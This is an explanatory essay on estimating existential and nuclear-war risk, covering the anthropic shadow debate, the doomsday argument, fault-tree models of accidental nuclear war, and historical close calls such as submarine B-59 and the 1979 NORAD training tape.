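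Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving 200,000 years (they give 1 in 200 million). They ask why such a lucky history could not instead have included an unusually fast route to science. Archaeological evidence gives their argument some support. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The timing of such advances evidently varied a good deal, but these finds are of art and tools, and science came much later.

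### The date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that selection could not distort, so that they could put an upper bound on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that would permanently sterilise a planet. For some of these catastrophes, other planets provide such evidence. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and people on Earth would probably have survived to notice if another planet had.

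This check does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or find the remains of places it had already destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed earlier. If vacuum decay typically struck a region within a billion years, a planet that formed a billion years later than another would have 37 percent of the earlier planet's chance of lasting until observers evolved. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early, so Earth's late formation would be surprising.

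To turn this into a bound, they multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives to date *t* if catastrophes come once every τ years on average. The unknown time that observers take to evolve cancels out because it reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor. They found that τ is at least 2.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence and at least 1.1 billion at 99.9 percent.

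The method works only for hazards that exist even without observers. A planet that formed late was exposed to vacuum decay for longer before its first observers appeared, but it was not exposed to nuclear war until observers built the weapons. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore exclude nuclear weapons, engineered microbes and nanotechnology from their bound. They can still bound the risk from particle accelerators, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. If natural collisions would trigger a catastrophe at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, as a safety report for the Brookhaven laboratory suggested, the annual risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion.

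### The case against the shadow

The toy model correctly describes what survivors find. But Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors should still take the observed frequency at face value, because their survival is itself evidence that the danger is low.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They know that each eruption had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11, the rate in their record, or 1 in 2, the rate after the 5.5-fold correction.

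| Evidence | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 10% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record of one eruption in 11 periods is more typical of the dangerous planet. But the first row shows that almost nobody survives on the dangerous planet, and this has a much larger effect on the odds. The combined odds of 72 to 1 are exactly what the inhabitants would have calculated if eruptions were harmless. Given one eruption, the chance that it spared them is 10 percent at either rate, so surviving it does not help them choose between the rates. Thomas calls the shadow argument base-rate neglect because it uses the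 second row without the first.

He then asks whether it matters that the inhabitants could not have found a fatal eruption in their past. He imagines Jill, a Martian who faces no such danger and studies the Earth. She could have found everyone on Earth dead, but she finds people alive and one eruption in their history, and nobody disputes that she can use both facts. An inhabitant of the Earth has the same information about its history. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are, which is not evidence about volcanoes.

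The analogy with ordinary survivorship bias depends on how the survivors were chosen. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their age is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because she would have found some centenarians anyway. Their survival would be good evidence if she had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100. The dispute is partly about which of these cases resembles humanity's position.

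Thomas makes the same objection to the correction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They take as given that humanity lasted long enough to produce observers, and use only the rest of the record as evidence. But if observers take 200,000 years to appear, their existence shows that humanity survived for 200,000 years. When Thomas includes this evidence, all four models give the original likelihood, e^(−μt). He also uses the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay to recalculate Tegmark and Bostrom's bound, and gets a minimum of about 4.5 billion years between events, stricter than their 2.5 billion.

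The selection effect does bias estimates of how dangerous habitable planets are in general, which is what Ćirković wanted to know. If some planets are much safer than others, most observers will live on the safer ones, and their histories will make the average planet look too safe. But to forecast the Earth's future, we need the rate of catastrophes on the Earth, and its history is direct evidence of that.

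### Rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Thomas's argument assumes that people can treat their own existence as evidence in the ordinary way. Philosophers have proposed several rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers in whichever world is real. Under the self-indication assumption, she also considers a world more likely in proportion to the number of observers it contains.

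Jessica Taylor tests both rules on the Cold War in a forum post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. She supposes that the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, with both equally likely beforehand. A person living after the Cold War can rule out the worlds that ended. That leaves 1 percent of the dangerous worlds and 90 percent of the safer ones, so the probability that the danger was high falls to 1 in 91, or 1.1 percent. Both rules give this answer because all the remaining worlds have the same population. Under the self-indication assumption, the starting probability is 44 percent instead of 50, because the dangerous worlds contain fewer people on average.

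The anthropic shadow argument requires a person to treat her own existence as certain, however great the danger was. Its defenders usually reply that nobody could ever observe their own non-existence. Critics have tested the idea with a version of Russian roulette. Suppose a player picks at random between a gun that fires nine times in ten and one that fires once in ten, and survives the first shot. If her survival is no evidence about which gun she picked, she has no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. Yet a plan to keep the same gun gives a 41 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while a plan to switch gives only 9 percent. It is hard to accept a rule for action that rates these choices as equally good.

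The case for an anthropic shadow is stronger if there are many inhabited planets. Some will then survive for a long time even if the danger is high, so it is no surprise that someone has a long record. The shadow follows if we reason as though each of us were a random member of the group of observers at the same stage of their planet's history. But we then have to say what counts as the same stage, which might be the age of the planet, of life or of language, and explain why people at earlier stages do not count. If they do, long survival is again evidence of low risk, although under some rules for reasoning population size has other effects too.

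The doomsday argument uses these effects to make a purely statistical estimate of when humanity will end. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, starts from about 100 billion human births so far and assumes that a person's place in the order of all births, past and future, is equally likely to be early or late. The chance that at least *B* more people will be born is then 1/(1 + B/r), where *r* is the number born already. This is Sevilla and Erdil's formula with births in place of years. At 140 million births a year, Simpson gets an extinction risk of about 0.2 percent a year, or 13 percent by 2100. The main objection uses the self-indication assumption, under which a world with ten times as many people is ten times as likely to contain any given person. If that is right, it exactly offsets the argument's shift towards a small total. Simpson replies that a large number of observers could equally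 well be spread over many small civilisations, which would leave the forecast for this one unchanged. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, rejects the argument, holding that people should normally match their confidence to the chances they know. Whether or not the argument is sound, its estimate uses no information about weapons or crises, so it would stay the same if every state gave up its nuclear arsenal.

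### Nuclear war and its close calls

For nuclear war, even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow in full needs only a small correction. Suppose that wars occur at a rate μ and that each has probability *Q* of leaving people able to look back. Among histories that still have observers, wars occur at the lower rate *Q*μ. A record of 81 years without war therefore counts as only 81 × *Q* years of evidence. The table shows the previous section's estimates with this correction.

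| Chance that a nuclear war leaves observers | Years the record is worth | 95% upper bound on the annual rate | Laplace's rule for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 80.9 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 72.9 | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 40.5 | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 8.1 | 37% | 9.9% |
| 0% | 0 | none | 50% |

The top row fits the view that about one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, and the correction there is negligible. The 50 percent row also applies to someone who weights each history by its number of observers and expects a war to halve the population. The estimates in that row only double, and changing the prior can affect them more than that. Only someone who thinks nearly every nuclear war would leave nobody to study it has to discard most of the record.

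If billions of people had survived a nuclear war in 1962, people in 2026 would still find that war in the history books. This is true even though the war would almost certainly have prevented the birth of any particular person born after 1962. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with a similar point. If nuclear wars were frequent and usually survivable, most people would live after the first one and could find evidence of the mass deaths it caused. No such evidence exists, apart from the bombing of Japan.

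For extinction through nuclear war, the bottom row applies, since nobody could look back on it. On Thomas's view the 81 years still count as evidence, but they only put an upper bound of 3.7 percent on the annual risk, far above any estimate researchers take seriously. An analyst therefore loses little if the shadow removes this evidence, and can instead estimate how often nuclear war happens and how often such a war would lead to extinction.

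Because only survivors can look back, the record of close calls omits crises that killed everyone, but only those. If one crisis in five became a nuclear war, and one war in a thousand ended humanity, the record would omit one crisis in 5,000. Even if every nuclear war ended humanity, survivors would still find crises at four-fifths of the true rate, although all the crises they found would have ended without war.

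If nuclear war always left no survivors, the surviving record could also make a typical crisis look too mild. Suppose half of all crises had a 50 percent chance of ending in war and half had a 1 percent chance. Survivors would find about twice as many mild crises as dangerous ones. If wars were survivable, this bias would almost disappear, because crises that led to war would also be in the record. Selection therefore distorts the number of close calls less than it distorts their outcomes, which gives anyone who accepts the anthropic shadow more reason to study close calls.

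## Building a pathway model of nuclear war

To learn from a close call, an analyst has to know which further steps would have led to nuclear war. She builds a pathway model by defining the final event, listing the ways it could come about, and drawing a diagram of how the steps combine. She then gives each step a rate or a probability, works out how uncertain the overall estimate is, and checks which inputs affect it most.

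Researchers have rarely built pathway models of nuclear war. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) describes about ten attempts since 1981 to analyse the probability of nuclear war, most of which cover only one way a war could start.

### Fourteen ways for a nuclear war to start

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to list all the important pathways to nuclear war in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. The final event in their model is a nuclear attack by one state on another. A terrorist bomb counts only if it leads to such an attack.

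The scenarios fall into two groups, depending on what the attacking state's leaders believe. In six of them, the leaders know they are not under nuclear attack and strike first because of some other threat. In the other eight, they wrongly believe a nuclear attack has begun and launch what they think is retaliation.

| Belief of the attacking state | Scenario | Example of an incident |
|---|---|---|
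| Threatened, but not under nuclear attack | Direct war, deliberate escalation | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 |
| | Proxy war, deliberate escalation | Korean War |
| | Crisis, deliberate escalation | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| | Direct war, unintended escalation | Arab-Israeli war, 1967 |
| | Proxy war, unintended escalation | None found |
| | Crisis, unintended escalation | Soviet submarine B-59, 1962 |
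| Under nuclear attack, after a real explosion | Unauthorised use of a state's weapon | Soviet coup attempt, 1991 |
| | Weapon built by a non-state group | Aum Shinrikyo's search for uranium, 1992 |
| | Accident on home soil | Goldsboro bomber crash, 1961 |
| | Accident on foreign soil | None found |
| Under nuclear attack, after a false alarm | Military exercise | Able Archer, 1983 |
| | Non-military event | Norwegian research rocket, 1995 |
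| | Human error | NORAD training tape, 1979 |
| | Technical fault | Faulty computer chip, 1980 |

In a direct war, a nuclear-armed state is one of the main belligerents, while in a proxy war it only supports one. Escalation can be unintended, for example when one side's conventional attacks happen to threaten the other's nuclear forces.

Baum and colleagues also collected 60 historical incidents, including the bombing of Japan, but they declined to give a probability because they thought an estimate at that stage would take considerable guesswork and probably be quite wrong. To turn the incidents into probabilities, they would have had to judge how close each one came to war, and historians disagree about that. The number of incidents under each heading is also unreliable, because they searched harder for some kinds than for others and the United States discloses more than most nuclear states.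 The political scientist Andrew Bennett similarly argues that secrecy keeps the known list of close calls incomplete and biased. Even so, Baum and colleagues think a numerical estimate is possible with more work.

### From a diagram to a number

A fault tree is a diagram with the final event at the top and its causes below, joined by AND or OR. When several things must all happen, they are joined by AND, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If a warning system produces two false alarms a year and one in 50 reaches the country's leaders, leaders face a false alarm 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. When any one of several things is enough, they are joined by OR, and the analyst adds their rates. At the top of the tree for nuclear war, Baum and colleagues have a single OR:

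λ = λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂

Here λ is the annual rate of nuclear war, λ₁ is the rate of threats that might provoke a deliberate first strike, and P₁ is the chance that such a threat does provoke one. Similarly, λ₂ is the rate of false beliefs of being under attack, and P₂ is the chance that such a belief leads to a strike. Each of the fourteen scenarios belongs to one of the two terms.

The addition works only if each war is counted under one heading. A war that starts from a false alarm during a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, for example, could be counted under either crises or false alarms, and an analyst who counts it under both will overstate the total.

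### Hellman's calculation for a Cuban crisis

In 2008, Hellman published what he believes was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He worked alone and kept the task manageable by considering only wars that arise from a crisis over Cuba. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) explains the calculation for students.

| Step | Evidence | Estimate |
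|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 3 times in 50 years | 6% a year |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 of those 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Opinions of people involved in 1962 | 10 to 50% |
| The use grows into full-scale nuclear war | No record | 10 to 50% |
| All four steps | | 0.02 to 0.5% a year |

The three events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the 1962 crisis; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Hellman considered lowering the one-in-three estimate because leaders may have learned from 1962, but he kept it because the two later events suggested to him that they had not learned enough.

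The first two steps rest on the same piece of evidence, which is that there was one Cuban crisis in 50 years. If Hellman had found six initiating events instead of three, the rate would have been 12 percent a year and the chance of each leading to a crisis one in six, but the product would still have been 2 percent a year. He accepts that 1 or 4 percent could also be defended. With those figures, the final range would run from 0.01 to 1 percent.

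For the third step, the opinions of Kennedy's circle support probabilities from 1 to 50 percent. Hellman raised the bottom of the range to 10 percent because the less worried advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. Their ignorance of these weapons is a good reason to distrust their figures, but it doesn't establish 10 percent as the minimum. Using McGeorge Bundy's 1 percent instead would lower the bottom of the final range to 0.002 percent a year.

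The ends of Hellman's range are also less likely than the middle, because they require both uncertain probabilities to be at their lowest or both at their highest. We can estimate how much less likely with a Monte Carlo simulation, the usual way to carry uncertainty through a fault tree. We draw each of the two probabilities at random from between 10 and 50 percent, multiply to get the annual risk, and repeat this thousands of times. The average result is 0.18 percent a year, and 90 percent of the results fall between 0.05 and 0.38 percent.

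Hellman calls his range a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out every war that starts some other way. The range is a lower bound only if the four inputs are not too high. His estimate of 1 percent a year for nuclear war from all causes is a broader judgement and does not follow from this calculation.

### False alarms between the United States and Russia

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a different pathway in more detail. In this pathway, one country mistakes a false alarm for a real attack and launches its missiles, believing it must do so before incoming missiles can destroy its ability to respond.

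In the American system, a single sign of attack prompts a Missile Display Conference, where operators check the signal. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If the participants have high confidence in the warning, the meeting becomes a Missile Attack Conference, where the president decides whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's system works in roughly the same way.

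The model's false-alarm data come from the United States between 1977 and 1983. There were between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year, and 999 in total. There were two Threat Assessment Conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. No Missile Attack Conference is known to have taken place in the United States. The data are old because NORAD, the American warning command, stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s.

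False alarms are more dangerous in a crisis. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the likelihood of an attack, and a positive signal from any two of them was enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already provides one positive signal, so a single faulty sensor can provide the second. The model therefore treats an alarm that operators fail to explain in time as a serious warning only during a crisis.

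The next input is time. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that operators take about 3.5 minutes on average to explain a false alarm, and that the chance it is still unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−w/3.5). If Russia seems to be under attack by land-based missiles during a crisis, its leaders have about 16 minutes to respond, and about 1 percent of false alarms remain unexplained that long. If the missiles seem to come from a submarine near the coast, leaders have about 20 seconds, and about 91 percent of false alarms are still unexplained by then.

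Barrett and colleagues drew on Hellman for the chance of a crisis. Their most likely value is 2 percent a year, with limits of 0 and 6 percent. In their model, a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days, so the two countries would spend about 14 hours a year in crisis on average.

The computer drew a value for every input, calculated the risk, and repeated this 10,000 times. Barrett and colleagues ran the model once assuming launches were possible at any time and once assuming they were possible only in a crisis.

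| Annual probability of inadvertent war | Median | Mean | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch possible at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02 to 7% |
| Launch possible only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001 to 5% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of the runs gave very high risks. The mean is the right figure for a single probability of war next year, because it weights every possible rate by its plausibility. The median is less sensitive to a few extreme inputs.

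The model's results depended most on the launch decision, the decision time, the number of Threat Assessment Conferences, and whether an apparent attack came from land or sea. They depended little on the chance of nuclear terrorism, although it was one of the least certain inputs. In the main version of the model, ordinary false alarms reached leaders more than ten times as often as false alarms caused by a terrorist bomb.

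### One branch by hand

The calm-period branch has only three steps. The table uses the average value of each input and leaves out terrorism.

| Step | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm causes a Threat Assessment Conference | 6 in 7 years, in each of two countries | 1.71 a year |
| The alarm goes to the country's leaders | 0 of an estimated 63 since 1975 | 1 in 65 |
| The leaders launch | 0 of 1 | 1 in 3 |
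| All three steps | | 0.9% a year |

This agrees with the published results, where allowing launches in calm periods raises the mean from about 1 percent to about 2.

Nobody has ever launched missiles in response to a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues had no frequency for the third step, and they had no usable one for the second. They estimated both with Laplace's rule, so each is a zero-event estimate. The 63 in the table is the number of Threat Assessment Conferences both countries would have held over 37 years at the 1977 to 1983 rate. The launch decision has one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which Russian leaders considered and did not respond to. There is no case during a crisis, so the model starts from an even chance of launch.

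The result depends mostly on these two steps. Replacing Laplace's prior with the Jeffreys prior lowers the branch's estimate from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues count the Norwegian rocket as a warning that reached leaders when they estimate the launch decision, but they estimate the second step as if no warning ever had. Counting the rocket in the second step as well would double the result.

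The rate of false alarms, the best-documented input, hardly affects the branch. If there were half as many alarms in both the past and the future, leaders would face fewer false alarms, but the record would also contain fewer stopped alarms, so Laplace's rule would give each new one nearly twice the chance of reaching them. The total would fall by about 3 percent. Barrett and colleagues noticed this effect in their own tests. In practice, the three steps reduce to the rate implied by 37 years without a false alarm reaching leaders, multiplied by a one in three chance of launch. If only the future alarm rate fell, the risk would fall in proportion.

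The calm-period result is therefore closer to an estimate from a survival record than the diagram suggests. Barrett and colleagues also compared their model with the actual record. They calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war would rule out an annual risk above 8 percent, and their means were well below that. They also note that their median is close to Hellman's 1 percent a year. This agreement is weak support for their model, because they used his crisis rate as an input and his figure covers every kind of nuclear war.

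More surprisingly, the crisis branch implies roughly 0.4 inadvertent launches per crisis, given a mean risk of 1 percent a year and a crisis in about 2.7 percent of years. Allowing for rounding, the figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. If that seems too high, the first assumption to question is the even chance of launch, which reflects a lack of evidence.

### How these models go wrong

Both models leave out pathways. Hellman's covers only Cuba, and the false-alarm model covers only the United States and Russia and omits every deliberate first strike. Barrett and colleagues think that omitted failures may make their overall figure too low, although some of their inputs, such as a crisis rate drawn mostly from the Cold War, are probably too high. They do not know which error is larger.

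Steps that look independent may share a cause. In a 1985 study that Baum reviews, Barbara Marsh calculated how often false alarms from satellites and from radar would coincide. With about one false alarm a year and a window of 27 minutes, the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile, she got a chance of about 1 in 20,000 a year. She treated the two alarms as unrelated. If just one false alarm in 1,000 had a cause that set off both systems, such as a real rocket on a harmless flight, the two would coincide about 20 times as often as she calculated. In 1961, US Strategic Air Command lost contact with both NORAD and an early-warning radar in Greenland at the same moment. Both links depended on one switch in Colorado, because the telephone company had not built the separate circuits it was supposed to.

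Political tension makes many steps in the pathway more likely at the same time. Suppose that countries spend 1 percent of the time in crisis. In calm periods there is one false alarm a year, and each alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a launch. In a crisis, alarms come at a rate of ten a year, and each has a 1 in 10 chance. The true rate of accidental war is then about 1 percent a year. An analyst who multiplied the average alarm rate by the average chance of launch would get 0.12 percent, about an eighth of the true figure. Barrett and colleagues avoid much of this error by using separate branches for calm and crisis periods.

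Errors also compound as a chain gets longer. If an analyst divides the path to war into ten steps and gives each a 50 percent chance, the product is about 1 in 1,000. If she gives each an 80 percent chance, it is about 1 in 9. Few people can reliably tell a 50 percent step from an 80 percent step. People also tend to forget that each probability should assume all the earlier steps have happened. By the eighth step of a crisis, leaders have already had seven bad decisions or pieces of bad luck, so the eighth is more likely than it would be on an ordinary day.

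One safeguard is to estimate several steps together and compare the result with the product of the separate estimates. The probabilities Hellman gave his last two steps in 2008 multiply to between 1 and 25 percent. Hellman (2022) estimated them as a single step, and put the chance that a crisis like that of 1962 would become a full-scale nuclear war above 10 percent. If his later judgement is right, the part of his earlier range below 10 percent was too low.

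A chain can also be too short because it leaves out a step. In the early 1980s the Romanian mathematician Bernard Bereanu concluded that nuclear war was certain to happen eventually. He assumed that missiles would keep getting faster and that a country would launch whenever it failed to explain an alarm in time, which left out the human decision about whether to launch. Baum points out that missile speeds have hardly changed, and that officers and leaders have declined to act on alarms they had not yet explained.

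### What happens when conditions change

With a pathway model, an analyst can change one input, such as submarine positions or alert levels, and recalculate the risk. An estimate based only on the record of 81 years without nuclear war would not change with these inputs. Barrett and colleagues recalculated the risk under two proposals. In one, missile submarines stay so far from the other country's coast that their missiles take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the other, a country secretly lowers its alert level half the time and does not launch on warnings during those periods.

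| Change | Median annual risk, launch possible at any time | Median annual risk, launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move them | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower it half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving submarines helps because it gives operators time to explain an alarm. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single figure, since many of the uncertain inputs are the same in every row. If the chance of launch is a tenth of what the model assumes, all the risks fall and moving submarines is still the better measure.

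But the table covers only accidental war. A country whose forces are on lower alert may be a more tempting target, and one that no longer expects an attack from nearby submarines may be easier to surprise. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the model, cautioned against recommending either measure before studying its effect on deliberate war. If both countries lower their alert half the time, the median annual risk of accidental war falls by 0.4 percentage points, so on these figures the policy reduces the total risk only if it adds less than that to the annual risk of a deliberate attack. Nobody has a good estimate of how much it would add. A 2016 report from RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for estimating even the effect on accidental war.

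Conditions have changed a good deal since 2013. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Ukrainian drones attacked Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and bases for Russian nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025.

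The false-alarm model has no input for the number of warheads, so the end of New START affects its estimate only if it makes crises more frequent or leaders more likely to believe a warning. Attacks on radars matter more directly because, according to a book on Russian nuclear forces that Barrett and colleagues quote, Russian doctrine allows leaders in a crisis to consider a first strike if someone attacks key parts of their warning system. The model includes accidental sensor failures but not attacks on sensors by a third country.

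The crisis rate is the easiest input to update. If an analyst now thinks that an American-Russian crisis has a 10 percent chance each year, nearly four times the model's average, the mean risk from crises rises from 1 to nearly 4 percent a year, and the total mean risk rises from 2 to nearly 5 percent.

An analyst can't count the whole war in Ukraine as one of the model's crises, which last a few weeks and involve nuclear forces on high alert. The model's results imply that a full year of such crisis would produce about six inadvertent launches, but there have been none since 2022. This suggests that the war has mostly been less dangerous than such a crisis, that the model's crisis inputs are much too high, or both. The analyst could add a third level of tension between calm and crisis, but she would have to estimate its alarm and launch probabilities with even less evidence.

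India and Pakistan need their own branch in the model. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and they have fought two wars since, in 1999 and 2025, a rate of about 7 percent a year. Neither war became nuclear, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 4 chance that the next one will, which puts the probability of nuclear war on this branch at 1.8 percent a year. If the chance were instead 1 in 100, the probability would be 0.07 percent a year. Two wars are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth, so the estimate depends on how near each war came to nuclear use.

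## Judging how close the nuclear close calls came

How close an incident came to nuclear war depends on what still had to happen before anyone used a weapon. A loud alarm in a command centre may have been several reliable checks away from a launch, while an argument on a submarine may have been one decision away. An analyst can compare incidents by asking the same questions about each:

1. What happened, and in what order?
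2. Which steps of a pathway to nuclear war did the incident complete?
3. Which safeguards remained?
4. Could a single cause have defeated several of those safeguards at once?
5. Who reported the incident, when, and how could they know?

People can fail from a shared cause, just as equipment can. Three officers who must all agree to a launch may be little better than one safeguard if they are all short of air, cut off from headquarters and convinced that they are under attack. The sources also matter, because most witnesses spoke years later, when they knew how the incident had ended and sometimes had a reputation to defend.

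| Incident | Furthest step reached | What still had to happen | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine B-59, October 1962 | The captain called for the nuclear torpedo (disputed) | Crew ready the torpedo and fire it | Recollections published since 1995 |
| Exercise tape, November 1979 | US missile crews on high alert | Officials believe the warning, president orders launch | American records |
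| Faulty chip, June 1980 | US bomber crews prepared to take off | The same | American records |
| Petrov's alarm, September 1983 | A duty officer received a satellite warning | Superiors and leaders believe it, leaders order launch | Petrov's own account |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | Soviet nuclear bombers on runway alert | Leaders decide an attack is coming and strike first | American intelligence, Soviet recollections |
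| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | The Russian president activated his command case | Leaders believe a larger attack is under way, order launch | President Yeltsin's statement |

### Submarine B-59

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, write that the torpedo was about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy, unaware of these weapons, hunted the submarines and dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to make them surface. On 27 October its destroyers used these charges against B-59, one of the four submarines.

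The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes nearly flat batteries, temperatures of 45 to 50°C and men fainting from bad air. After about four hours there was a stronger explosion. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and shouted that war might already have started. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to prepare it. Then he controlled his anger, consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface.

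In the popular version, Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war by refusing to consent. According to The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), Maslennikov had agreed to the order, two officers' approval would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov was on board only by coincidence. Orlov's account includes neither a vote nor a veto. Baum and colleagues trace the veto story to an American newspaper report from October 2002.

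They contrast it with an interview cited from the work of Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian of the Soviet submarine mission. In it, the submarine's communications officer, who may have been Orlov himself, said that Arkhipov helped calm the captain but that the crew never came close to launching the torpedo on purpose. He thought an accident was the real danger. Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that the commanders of the other submarines also doubted Savitsky would have given the order.

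Savranskaya (2005), however, concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that conditions on the submarines might have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. In 2012 she interviewed Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded one of the other submarines, and the National Security Archive (2022) published his different account of what happened on B-59. In his telling, B-59 had already surfaced when American aircraft swept it with searchlights and fired their cannon nearby. Savitsky thought that war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. He could not get below because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

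Orlov and Ketov disagree about whether B-59 was underwater and whether the torpedo officer received the order. Neither saw what happened on the tower, since Orlov was below and Ketov was on another submarine. Two more of B-59's officers later supported the claim that Savitsky gave the order, but they had not been on the tower either.

*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk given in Moscow in 1997, is the only known public account by Arkhipov, who was aboard B-59, and it does not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He recalls that the searchlights blinded the captain, Savitsky, who for a moment could not give any orders. He says that if Savitsky had dived at the first burst of gunfire, nobody below would have asked whether the aircraft was shooting at the submarine or past it, and adds, "That is war." The National Security Archive treats the talk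 as implicit confirmation of the incident, but Arkhipov may have been describing only a hypothetical. He had reason to say little, because he regarded the first newspaper article about the torpedo as part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The report that the commanders drafted for Moscow in December 1962 does not mention an incident on B-59.

The sources also conflict over what else could have stopped a launch. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, write that all four submarines had authority to launch without approval from central command. A report in the Southeast Missourian on a Russian book about the mission says only the Soviet defence minister could authorise the use of a nuclear torpedo. The captain of B-130, another of the four, ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, but the officer responsible for it said he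 could not arm it without permission from headquarters. The captain then told his subordinates that he had never intended to fire it, because the explosion would have destroyed their submarine. Burr and Blanton say he gave the order to impress his political officer.

This suggests that Savitsky would have met further resistance even without Arkhipov. But a rule requiring permission is weaker than a technical lock, and according to Bennett's *Historical Case Study*, American and Soviet leaders gave submarine commanders the means to launch without a code from the national leadership. The officers who might have objected were also enduring the same heat as their captain and knew as little as he did. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov was an effective safeguard because he saw something Savitsky had missed.

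The recollections published since 1995 make it fairly likely that Savitsky thought he was at war and called for the torpedo. They do not show that anyone prepared it, or that Arkhipov's consent was the last obstacle. The Russian files on the mission, which are still secret, might at least settle what the captains' orders allowed.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD displayed a major Soviet attack because a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer. Missile crews went on high alert and bomber crews prepared to take off. Officials at a threat assessment conference, the middle stage of the American review process, found that satellites and radars showed no attack, and ended the meeting after six minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip set off repeated alerts at Strategic Air Command. Bomber crews got ready again,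 but other warning systems showed no attack.

Both incidents are alarming because forces began to prepare before anyone found the fault. The training tape simulated an attack, so the display alone might not have revealed the mistake. During a crisis, the Soviet Union could also have thought the American preparations meant the United States was about to strike.

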